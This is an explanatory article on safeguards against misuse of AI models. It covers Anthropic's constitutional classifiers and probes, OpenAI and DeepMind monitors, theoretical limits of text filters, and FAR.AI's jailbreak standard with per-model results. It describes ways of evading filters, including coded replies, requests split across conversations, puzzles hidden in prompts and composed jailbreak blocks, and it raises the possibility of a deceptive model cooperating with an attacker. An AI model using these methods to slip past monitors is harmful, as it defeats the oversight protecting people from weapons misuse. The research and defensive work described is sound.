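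For the version that faced the bug bounty, the team also automated red teaming by using a helpful-only model to generate new jailbreaks from descriptions of known ones, first as an outline of a long conversation and then turn by turn. Many of these attacks avoided the target's refusals but didn't get an answer to the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The team therefore kept only attacks whose replies overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer to that question. It balanced them with a similar number of innocent questions on dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together these additions made up less than 2% of the training data. The team left them out of a later chemical-weapons version because the innocent questions were too close to the forbidden categories and confused the classifier.

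The constitution describes only content, so someone still has to choose which techniques for disguising that content to include in the classifier's training. Sharma and colleagues checked whether the choice mattered by testing on 5,681 attacks built from techniques absent from the augmentation. The guarded system blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for Claude's own refusals. The classifiers had clearly learned to recognize more than the disguises used in training, although members of the same team put together both the training techniques and the test.

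The same method lets Anthropic respond to new attacks. When someone reports a jailbreak, a language model writes variations on it and the team trains a new classifier on them. Anthropic tried this on about 16,000 old red-team prompts. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, but deploying a new classifier can take days.

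### Stopping a reply partway through

The 2025 system has two classifiers, both language models that Anthropic fine-tuned for the job. The input classifier reads the conversation inside a template that ends with an unfinished sentence about whether the conversation was harmful. Its score is the probability that it completes the sentence with the harmful verdict.

The team also trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up a code with the model, whatever the code would be used for. The output classifier receives only the reply, so it cannot decode a reply written in a code that the user explained in the prompt. Anthropic set out to forbid certain content but ended up also forbidding a type of input, because the output classifier could not enforce the content rule alone.

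Chat assistants show their replies word by word, so an output classifier that ran only on complete replies would flag a harmful one after the user had read it. Anthropic's classifier therefore makes a prediction at every token. An extra layer produces a number $z$, and the function $\sigma$ converts it into a probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the probability passes the threshold, generation stops.

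For a reply of $T$ tokens, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_t)$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. It helps the classifier keep its general grasp of language, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the second term, $y$ is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and $p_t$ is the prediction after $t$ tokens. The binary cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ equals $-\ln p_t$ for a harmful reply and $-\ln(1-p_t)$ for a harmless one, so the loss is largest when the classifier is confidently wrong.

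The prediction $p_t$ changes during training:

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s)$$

At the start of training, $\omega$ is 0 and the prediction at each token is that token's own score. Three quarters of the way through training, $\omega$ reaches 1, and from then on the prediction is the highest score of any token so far.

Suppose the murderer in the bookseller's novel is the cook, the threshold is 0.6, and the assistant is about to write the harmless words "The cook killed time". The scores below are invented.

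| | The | cook | killed | time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token score | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Running maximum | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Loss using token score | 0.04 | 0.37 | 1.27 | 0.22 |
| Loss using running maximum | 0.04 | 0.37 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

Generation stops at "killed", before the assistant can write the fourth word, which would have shown that the sentence was harmless. If training used only the token scores, the loss at the fourth word would be small, because the score has come back down by then. With the running maximum, the false alarm also adds to the loss at every later token, which raises the total from 1.91 to 2.96. This matches actual use, where the system cannot undo a decision to stop. Sharma and colleagues introduce the maximum gradually because, under it, only the highest-scoring token receives a training signal, which can make training unstable.

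The system can also stop a reply too late. In a test on 10,000 replies to jailbreaks, it blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases the text released before the stop was already enough to count as harmful. During the bounty, a bug in the surrounding software also let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

Classifiers the size of the assistant would be expensive, so for the later chemical-weapons version the team built both the input and output classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is smaller than the model they protected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the assistant, mostly for reading prompts. Conversations in the team's sample averaged 19,323 tokens of input and 607 tokens of reply, so almost 97% of the text that the two classifiers processed was input. The estimate assumes that the output classifier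 reads each finished reply once, which is simpler than checking the reply as it appears.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier that reads the prompt and reply together. They did this because attackers had found ways to make the prompt and the reply each look harmless on its own. The change needed no new kind of training, since the team took its usual input classifier and kept running it past the prompt as the reply appeared, a batch of tokens at a time.

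The change increased the classifiers' compute by 50%, because a Haiku-sized model now read the replies instead of a smaller one. The assistant's total compute rose by a smaller percentage. The paper reports the compute of each later design relative to the old pair of classifiers.

| Design | Relative cost of classifiers |
|---|---|
| Input classifier and output classifier | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 |
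| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 |

The third design is a cascade, in which a cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. Only the better one can refuse, so the cheap one can raise false alarms without annoying anybody. It costs about a third as much to run as the better one and sends on about 10% of traffic. If the better classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs

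$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

and about 77% of that is the cheap classifier, because it never gets to skip anything.

Moving from the exchange classifier to the cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Much of that saving came from newer models and more efficient software, which the team introduced at the same time. The updated second-stage classifier would have cut compute threefold on its own, and adding the first stage accounts for roughly another factor of two.

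### Probes on the model's activations

The team further reduced the computation needed for the first stage by replacing its separate model with a linear probe. When Claude processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally discards. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Because Claude has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version would take about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

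A probe that scores every token separately will sometimes react to a single odd one. The team therefore trains it on an average over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

These are raw scores, before $\sigma$, so a negative number means "probably harmless". If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4 and the system does not act, even though the 8 alone would indicate near-certain harm. A window of sixteen tokens was about the best in the team's tests, and much longer ones did worse. In use, the system replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into a running figure, so it needs to store only one number.

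The labels cause another problem. Each exchange has one label for the whole text, yet a harmful exchange may begin innocently. "The cook killed" could lead to the murderer's victim or to an idle afternoon. A loss that counted every token equally would push the probe towards a score of 50% all through that shared opening, even where nothing harmful has happened yet. The team gives each position a weight instead:

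$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The parameter $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores, and the team set it to 1. If the averaged scores at four positions are −4, −4, 0 and 3, the last position gets about 95% of the weight and the first two get about 0.1% each. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the innocent opening low scores with almost no training penalty. In a harmless exchange, most of the weight falls on the worst false alarm, the one that would have stopped the reply. The weighting works much like the running maximum of 2025, but it still gives every position some training signal. It also worked better for probes.

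On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, a probe using all of the model's layers let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. That was nearly as good as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either one alone or averaging two separate classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. The researchers chose the best weights on the same data used for the comparison, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

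In the final system, a probe reads everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. For those exchanges, the deciding score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, so the classifier has largely cancelled the alarm. The classifier cannot correct the opposite mistake, because an exchange that the probe scores too low never reaches it, and the user gets the reply.

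The paper reports that the final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive of the four designs, and about 29 times less than the old pair. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it would add roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. At 1%, the added compute is no longer much of a reason to avoid running such a filter on every conversation.

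### Layered classifiers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also had a cascade by 2025, but its first stage screens by topic. A fast classifier decides whether a message is about biology or, in later versions, computer security. If it is, a slower model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about where the reply falls in a written taxonomy of threats, and blocks it if the risk is high. Anthropic's first stage looks for harm, so it should clear an ordinary question about cell division, which OpenAI's would pass to the slower model. OpenAI's approach sends more innocent traffic to the slower model, but an attacker has to disguise the whole subject to avoid that review.

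In July 2026, with GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations in the family's two larger models. When a classifier detects a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, then blocks the reply or lets it continue. In the bookseller's example, the reply would pause briefly after "The cook" and then go on to say that the cook had killed time.

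OpenAI also reports how much its monitors catch on a deliberately difficult test set. In biology they caught 87.7% at the prompt, 89.7% at the reply and 94.8% overall. In computer security the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. If "overall" means a catch at either point, and if the two checks made independent mistakes, the overall figures would have been about 99% and 95%. Most of the computer-security cases that got past one check evidently got past the other too, so the two checks together add less protection than their separate scores suggest.

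OpenAI's next large change was to the model itself. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, a stronger model than GPT-5.6, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of computer-security jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave its monitors more context to read for accounts it considers high-risk, so that they can detect misuse spread over several conversations.

Google DeepMind's published work concerns a narrower task. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the input, and the paper leaves replies to future work. The system allows prompts with low probe scores, acts against those with high scores, and passes the rest to a language model. When the language model handled 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either part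 alone, though the error bars are wide. A cheaper setting still beat the language model alone at about one-fiftieth of its cost.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. A probe that averages its scores over a whole prompt can miss one harmful paragraph in a hundred harmless pages, and training on long prompts took more than ten times as much compute as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues got better results from probes that score a prompt by its worst part. One of their best takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Anthropic's system works in nearly the same way, keeping a moving average and stopping the first time it gets too high.

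The two companies differ on how well probes withstand attackers. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other safeguards because a user can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal activations. However, it compared individual classifiers on a fixed set of old attacks, so the comparison cannot show how a probe performs against attacks aimed at it. Anthropic's human testers did attack the finished system, but that system combined the probe with a classifier. Google DeepMind's researchers tried adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, and report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the attacks' success rate. They still recommend probes, mainly because probes take so little compute, and their findings helped Google deploy them in Gemini.

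## The case that no filter on text can enforce such a rule

Developers try to fix a classifier's mistakes with better training data, more context or a second stage. Several groups of theorists argue that some mistakes would remain after any such improvement, because no program that reads text can enforce a rule about meaning for every input. Their theorems rest on very different assumptions, which determine how much the designer of a weapons filter needs to worry.

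In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) define censorship as a function that leaves a permitted text unchanged and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as "I am unable to answer". The forbidden set $H$ contains every text outside the permitted set $P$. A perfect output filter would compute the censorship function without error.

A developer can define $P$ by form or by meaning. The bookseller could forbid the words "The cook did it", and a program could enforce that rule perfectly by searching for them. The assistant could still say that the murderer was whoever made the soup. A rule against revealing the murderer covers both sentences, but a filter can enforce it only by determining what a sentence means. Glukhov and colleagues call the first kind of rule syntactic and the second semantic. Harm taxonomies and classifier constitutions are semantic.

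### Rules about what a program will do

Glukhov and colleagues start with assistants that write code. Suppose a developer forbids programs that behave like malware. By Rice's theorem, published in 1953, if some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no algorithm can correctly sort every program into one group or the other. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. A filter that never made mistakes would have to settle the conjecture, along with every other question that someone could build into a program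 this way. Seeing the forbidden action would prove that the program is unsafe, but running it for any length of time without seeing that action would not prove that it is safe.

The argument assumes that replies can be programs, that the rule judges what a program does, and that the program can run forever. The argument depends most on the last assumption. Real computers have limited memory and assistants write replies of limited length, so Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems.

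Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every finite text, an error-free filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the rule forbids. If no algorithm can, any filter that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. But if replies have a maximum length, the forbidden ones form a finite list, which a filter could in principle store. In practice, nobody could write the list down, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{4699}$ different replies of a thousand tokens.

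Limiting the running time has a similar result. If the rule covers only a program's first $T$ steps, a filter can check it by running the program for $T$ steps. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that never errs must take nearly that long on some programs, so checking them is about as slow as running them. Such rules are easier to enforce on software agents. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a list of forbidden actions exactly if it sees each action in advance and can stop it. No such monitor exists for what a person does after reading a reply.

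A worst-case theorem does not show how often the worst case occurs or how much effort an attacker needs to reach it. This is a strong objection to the undecidability argument. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical". Amer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed distribution of replies, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden reply and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as the developer likes, but they give no general way to build it.

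Attackers do not send typical traffic, though, so a low average error is not enough. Amer and colleagues put the expected loss per use at no less than

$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that the user is an attacker, $\sigma$ is the chance that the attacker then gets a forbidden reply past the filter, and $\lambda$ is the least damage such a reply does. If one use in a million is hostile, one hostile use in a hundred succeeds, and a success costs a billion dollars, the expected loss is at least $10 per use, however well the filter handles everyone else. The formula also holds for rules that an algorithm can decide. What matters is $\sigma$, and undecidability gives no estimate of it.

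The undecidability argument is weak when applied to instructions that people read. A chemist can tell whether a page explains how to make a nerve agent without predicting the behaviour of a program that runs forever. Amer and colleagues extend their result to harmful instructions, but only for an idealised recipient who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory.

### Replies in a code that the filter cannot read

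The second theorem in *LLM Censorship* is more troubling because it applies to replies of limited length. It starts from the reasonable idea that if a text is forbidden, so is a translation of it that the user can translate back. Glukhov and colleagues extend this idea to every reversible transformation and call the premise invariance. They also assume that the model can apply any transformation the user describes, and that the filter sees only the reply and does not know which transformations the user can reverse.

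These premises imply that a filter must permit either every reply or none. Suppose it permits reply $a$ and forbids reply $b$. Some reversible transformation swaps the two, so a user who knows that transformation might have received $a$ as a coded version of $b$. By invariance, the filter must then forbid $a$, a contradiction. In the bookseller's case, "Dinner was at eight" could mean that the cook did it, and nothing in the sentence would show that.

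The theorem depends on invariance, which makes the status of a reply depend on what the reader knows, so inspecting the reply alone cannot settle it. Amer and colleagues avoid the theorem by treating the forbidden set as a fixed list of texts. A developer who does the same can in principle have an exact filter, but has to accept that some permitted replies will carry forbidden content to a reader with the key. To forbid those replies too, the developer would have to define $H$ as something other than a set of replies. This seems to me to defeat output-side specification in its pure form.

 

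Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover a filter that reads both sides of the conversation. Anthropic's move to an exchange classifier, which does this, fits the theory well. Reading the prompt helps because the user has to explain the code somewhere, although in theory it can again be undecidable what a set of instructions will make the model do.

The practical reply has weakened since 2023. Glukhov and colleagues noted that models of the time made arithmetic mistakes and might fail to apply a complicated transformation, but expected code tools to fix this. Models now follow long, exact instructions much better. The reply now depends on how hard it is for an attacker to get the instructions past an input check and for the model to answer accurately in the disguised form, which only experiments can show.

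### Forbidden wholes from permitted parts

The combination argument needs no code, and it applies to rules about form as well as meaning. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text $w$ as

$$w = S(e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_n)$$

where the $e_i$ are permitted parts and $S$ is the structure that joins them. If a user knows $S$ and requests each part in a separate conversation, a filter can judge every reply correctly and the user still ends up with $w$. They credit Isaac Asimov with an early version, in which several robots each perform an innocent task and together poison someone.

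Even if a filter permits only two different replies, each reply can carry one bit, so enough of them could in principle carry any text. This again assumes that the model will encode its answers on request. The method is also slow, since a thousand tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary would take about 15,600 replies.

How much the argument proves depends on what the user already knows. Every useful filter permits the letters that make up any text, but someone who can arrange them into a recipe already has the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues make this point too, and say that the risk needs to be judged case by case. The argument is strongest for an expert who knows how the parts fit together and lacks only a few of them. It is weaker for the novice whom Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop, because much of what a novice lacks is knowledge of how the parts fit together. The novice might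 get that from the model too, but then the filter has a chance to detect it.

The other important premise is that the filter checks each conversation separately. A company that reviews an account's whole history can look for patterns across conversations, as OpenAI has begun to do for accounts it considers high-risk. Glukhov and colleagues recommend such measures, including access controls and user monitoring, and conclude that censorship is a computer security problem rather than a machine learning problem. They also describe a much stricter filter that permits only templates the developer has approved in advance. If the prompts also come from a fixed list, a lookup table could replace the model.

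### Filters that compute less than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask how much computation a filter needs. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create and slow to solve. One kind asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. The solver starts with $r$ and squares it $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ each time. Cryptographers believe that there is no substantially faster way without the primes, even with many computers working in parallel.

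With $r = 2$, $t = 10$ and $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$, the solver needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The creator knows the primes, so can replace the exponent $2^{10} = 1024$ with 4, its remainder after division by $6 \times 10 = 60$, and compute $2^4 = 16$. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large $t$, the creator still finishes quickly, while the solver takes much longer.

For any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough, the theorem says there exist an attacker and a model that gives harmful replies to the attacker's prompts, such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish those prompts from innocent ones. This attacker writes prompts about as quickly as the source does. In the proof, the attacker hides an encrypted request and a puzzle in the random choices made in writing ordinary text. The model recovers those choices, solves the puzzle and answers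 the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle finds nothing unusual.

Ball and colleagues also prove versions with different requirements. In the table, an "efficient" filter is one whose running time grows at most polynomially, which covers any filter someone could realistically run.

| What the filter reads | Cryptographic assumption | What the model must do | Filters that fail |
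|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Repeated squaring has no shortcut | Find and solve hidden puzzles | Those much faster than the model |
| Prompts | One-way functions exist | Share a secret key with the attacker | All efficient filters |
| Prompts | Public-key encryption exists | Hold the private key to a public one | All efficient filters |
| Prompts and replies | Repeated squaring has no shortcut | Hide harmful content in its replies | All efficient filters, even slower than the model |

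A filter that rewrites suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them has the same limitation. Ball and colleagues show that if a hidden watermark can survive a certain class of edits, a harmful request can survive them too.

The assumption that filters are weaker than the model is realistic, because developers need filters that use little compute. Ball and colleagues add that if a filter were as capable as the model, the developer could use it as the assistant, but would still need to make sure it was safe. The assumption about the model is much less realistic. The theorem shows that a model with this flaw can exist, and the proof builds one that searches every prompt for puzzles. An attacker cannot count on somebody else's assistant doing this. A present-day assistant would probably have to work through the squarings in written reasoning or with a code tool, where a monitor could see them.

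Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but point out that contrived flaws have led to real attacks. In 2016 a thief used one to steal more than $60 million on Ethereum, a platform for automated contracts. That precedent is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it is weak evidence of how likely this particular flaw is. The theorems matter more if someone has tampered with the model or if the model is deceptive, since it might then cooperate with an attacker.

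The main theorem also concerns only prompt filters. Its model answers the hidden request openly, so an output classifier would receive the harmful text. The theorem does not cover probes either, because they read the model's activations, and Ball and colleagues consider only filters without access to the model's internals. This does not prove that a probe would work, but developers who add output classifiers and probes to a prompt filter are moving away from the setting where the impossibility holds.

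The theorem about replies rules out the first of those solutions only for harm that is hard to recognise. It assumes a standard of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult, and in the proof, applying that standard means solving a puzzle that would take exponential time. Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers. Weapons instructions for a novice are different, because the novice has to be able to read them. If the novice needs a key to decode them, this is the problem of coded replies again. Otherwise, a filter with enough expertise can read whatever the novice can.

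### Measuring what the attacker learns

If harmless replies can add up to a harmful answer, a developer could limit what the user learns instead of what each reply contains. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, distinguish an attacker who wants a particular forbidden output from one who wants to infer the answer to a forbidden question. For the second, they define impermissible information leakage as

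$$\text{IIL} = p_{\text{after}} \,\ln \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

where the two probabilities are the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before and after talking to the model. The factor in front gives more weight to attackers who end up nearly certain. Going from 10% to 90% and going from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold increases, but the first scores 1.98 and the second 0.02.

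Suppose the novel has five suspects, the reader thinks each is equally likely to be guilty, and the assistant gives the innocent suspects' alibis one at a time.

| Suspects cleared | Confidence that the cook did it | Total leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.61 |

The fourth alibi reveals far more than the first, though the two replies may be almost identical. A filter that judges each reply without the history cannot tell them apart.

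Glukhov and colleagues call a defence an information censorship mechanism if it keeps the expected leakage below a limit $\varepsilon$ for every set of $k$ questions. They prove that if each reply leaks at most $\varepsilon$, then $k$ replies leak at most $k\varepsilon$ plus a term for the dependence between them. That term can be much larger than $k\varepsilon$. Each alibi leaks 0.06 on its own, which would add up to about 0.22 for four, but the four together leak 1.61.

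One mechanism that meets the limit gives the model's real reply only some of the time and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply. The chance of a real reply is $\varepsilon$ divided by the worst leakage any single question could cause, up to a maximum of 1. If naming the murderer would leak 1.61 and the bookseller tolerates 0.1, the assistant answers about 6% of the time. To keep ten replies within the same total, even with no dependence between them, it could answer only 0.6% of the time. Innocent readers lose just as many answers. Another theorem bounds how useful any such mechanism can be to an honest user, and the bound is tightest when that user wants the same information as the attacker.

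This measure captures the harm better than a list of forbidden replies does, but it is difficult to use because the developer has to specify the forbidden questions, their answers and the range of beliefs that attackers might start with. The guarantee covers all possible prompts, so the developer doesn't have to list inputs, but still has to describe the attackers, which amounts to writing a threat model.

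The practical reply is also partly right here. Confidence in an answer is a natural measure for a murder mystery or a multiple-choice test, and Glukhov and colleagues used such a test to compare divided questions with an ordinary jailbreak. But someone making a weapon needs a working procedure, and being sure of one fact may bring them only slightly closer to it. The theorems establish that safety and usefulness conflict when attackers and honest users want the same knowledge, but the severity of the conflict depends on how much that knowledge helps an attacker cause harm.

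### Guarantees that hold for every prompt

Some guarantees are still possible despite the impossibility results. Emde and colleagues use a small guide model to check a large model's replies. For any prompt, this limits the probability of a particular reply $y$ to at most $2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$, where $G(y)$ is the probability the guide model assigns to $y$, $N$ is the reply's length, $T$ is the maximum number of replies sampled, and $k$ sets how strict the check is.

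Take a medical chatbot with $k = 5$ and one attempt. Suppose the guide gives a 20-token reply about tax fraud an average probability of 1/256, or $2^{-8}$, per token. The ceiling is

$$2^{5 \times 20} \times 2^{-8 \times 20} = 2^{-60}$$

or about one in $10^{18}$. For a reply about asthma, with an average of 1/8 per token, the formula gives $2^{40}$. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound has no effect on that reply. If the developer raises $k$ to 7.5 to reject fewer good answers, the ceiling for the tax-fraud reply rises to $2^{-10}$, about one in a thousand.

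Strict ceilings make the system reject good answers. In a medical test, Emde and colleagues set a ceiling of $10^{-5}$ for each off-topic reply in a sample, and the system rejected 15% of genuine medical answers. They also used a benchmark of biomedical questions, counting an answer only if it was correct and the system let it through. The score fell from 73.4% without the guarantee to 66.7% with a ceiling of $10^{-5}$, and to 47.7% with $10^{-10}$. A ceiling of $10^{-10}$ is close to what their example firm needed to limit forbidden replies to one a year.

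The guarantee is compatible with the impossibility theorems because the system does not classify replies by meaning. It makes unusual text improbable, but also rejects many good answers. The guide would assign a low probability to a reply in an unfamiliar code, but not to an ordinary medical sentence with a secret second meaning. It also scores replies without taking the question into account. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that could tell someone to shower "once a year", since that is a normal thing to say about tax returns.

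For misuse, the more serious limitation is that the method distinguishes between subjects but not between harmful and harmless replies within a subject. A guide trained on discussions of the bookseller's novel would treat "The cook did it" as ordinary, and one trained on chemistry might do the same with a dangerous synthesis. The method is much better suited to a health service that wants its chatbot to avoid tax fraud than to a company that wants its assistant to teach chemistry without helping to make weapons.

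Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, obtain a guarantee without defining harm at all. Their system has $k$ models, where $k$ is now simply a count, and aims to be nearly as safe as the safest $s$ of them. It draws a reply from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each model gives to that reply. It then accepts the reply with probability

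$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

and abstains after $R$ failed draws. Suppose there are three models, $s$ is 2, and the probabilities are 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.3. The system accepts the reply only about 0.15% of the time, because one model strongly favours it and the others do not. If all three probabilities are equal, it always accepts.

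For every prompt and every possible set of harmful replies, the chance of a harmful reply is at most $R$ times the average for the safest $s$ models. If that average is one in a million and $R$ is 10, the system's chance of giving a harmful reply is at most one in 100,000. This bound requires no taxonomy or trained classifier. The system again loses answers, because even harmless models may give very different probabilities to the same text, and it then abstains often. Kalai and colleagues also warn that leaked information can build up over repeated calls, and that the method may do less against jailbreaks than against hidden flaws planted in a single model. Many current jailbreaks work on several models, and on such a prompt even the safest models may be likely to give a harmful reply.

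## The case for listing the attacks after all

The guarantees that hold for every prompt make an assistant withhold many good answers. A developer who finds this unacceptable can choose a weaker goal and require the assistant to withstand a stated list of attacks. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published such a list, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, as a minimum for all leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the list and reports tests of four models against it.

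The list does not have to be complete, because FAR.AI uses it to catch weak models, not to certify strong ones. An assistant that withstands every listed attack may still fall to an unlisted one, but failing even one listed attack shows a weakness that people can exploit with techniques from public forums and that competitors already know how to fix. This is useful to know even if nobody can ever list every threatening input. FAR.AI suggests, for example, that governments could make the standard a condition of buying a model. Weak models also matter to everyone else, because a person refused by one company's assistant can try another's.

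### Building attacks from parts

Timm and colleagues took most of their techniques from papers, code repositories and online communities, and added a few of their own. They adapted most of what they found, because companies patch prompts that circulate widely. This gave them 67 building blocks of four kinds. The examples in the last column apply them to the bookseller's assistant, which must not name the murderer.

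| Kind of block | Number | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the request | Ask for the letter the detective writes to her sister |
| Augmentation | 21 | Adds context or pressure | Claim to be the novel's editor |
| Transform | 17 | Changes the form of the text | Write the request in French |
| Follow-up | 6 | Adds a fixed later message | Ask for more detail |

An attack has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transform and an optional follow-up. If every combination made sense, there would be

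$$23 \times 2^{21} \times 18 \times 7 \approx 6 \text{ billion}$$

of them, where the 18 and the 7 each include the option of using none. Many blocks do not fit together, but Timm and colleagues still count more than 100 million valid variants.

This is a threat set much like the one in the worst-case formula, except that a rule for combining techniques replaces the limit on how far an image may change. It can also include attacks that edits and paraphrases could not produce. The detective's letter is not a rewording of "Who did it?", but it is in the set once somebody lists letters as a core strategy. A request for casting notes is not included until somebody lists such requests too.

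The standard leaves out all adaptive search, in which an attacker sends a prompt to the live model, looks at the response and adjusts the next prompt. Even the standard's follow-up messages are fixed, whatever the model says. Timm and colleagues exclude adaptive search because running it for every variant and request would take too many resources, and they plan to cover it in later versions. The omission matters most for the models that do best on the test because, as they acknowledge, adaptive search can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

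### Four models and 1,500 variants

For the test, the team drew 1,000 variants at random, spread evenly over the core strategies, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 from blocks that tend to work. The attacks used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests are technical and specific enough that a harmless purpose is unlikely, and the other half have an obviously harmful aim.

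Running every variant on every request would have taken more than two million conversations, so the team screened the variants first. In each domain, a variant had to succeed on four of eight requests, then on half of 24 others. Variants that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 requests, and any that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost to find one at random |
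|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert variants were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The red-teamer had not tailored the variants to any model, so someone who focused on one of these two would probably do even better. Newer models are not always safer. Expert variants produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but they produced at least as many against Grok 4.5 in every other domain.

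Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. Filtering outside the model is a likely reason. When the team sent the requests without a jailbreak, Google's systems blocked nearly all the biology requests before Gemini wrote anything, but almost none in the other domains. Grok's systems blocked about four fifths in biology and far fewer elsewhere. Filters ahead of the model do not explain every failed search. OpenAI's systems let nearly all the chemistry requests through to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the search found no universal jailbreak there either, so the model's own refusals or a check on its replies must have stopped the attacks.

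The standard does not penalise an assistant for refusing harmless requests, so one that refused everything would pass. Brown and colleagues prevented this in their image contest by requiring the model to label ordinary photographs correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) does something similar for language models. Its index combines a test of common jailbreak techniques with tests of whether models still answer harmless requests. Without a similar measure, nobody can use FAR.AI's results to choose the better product.

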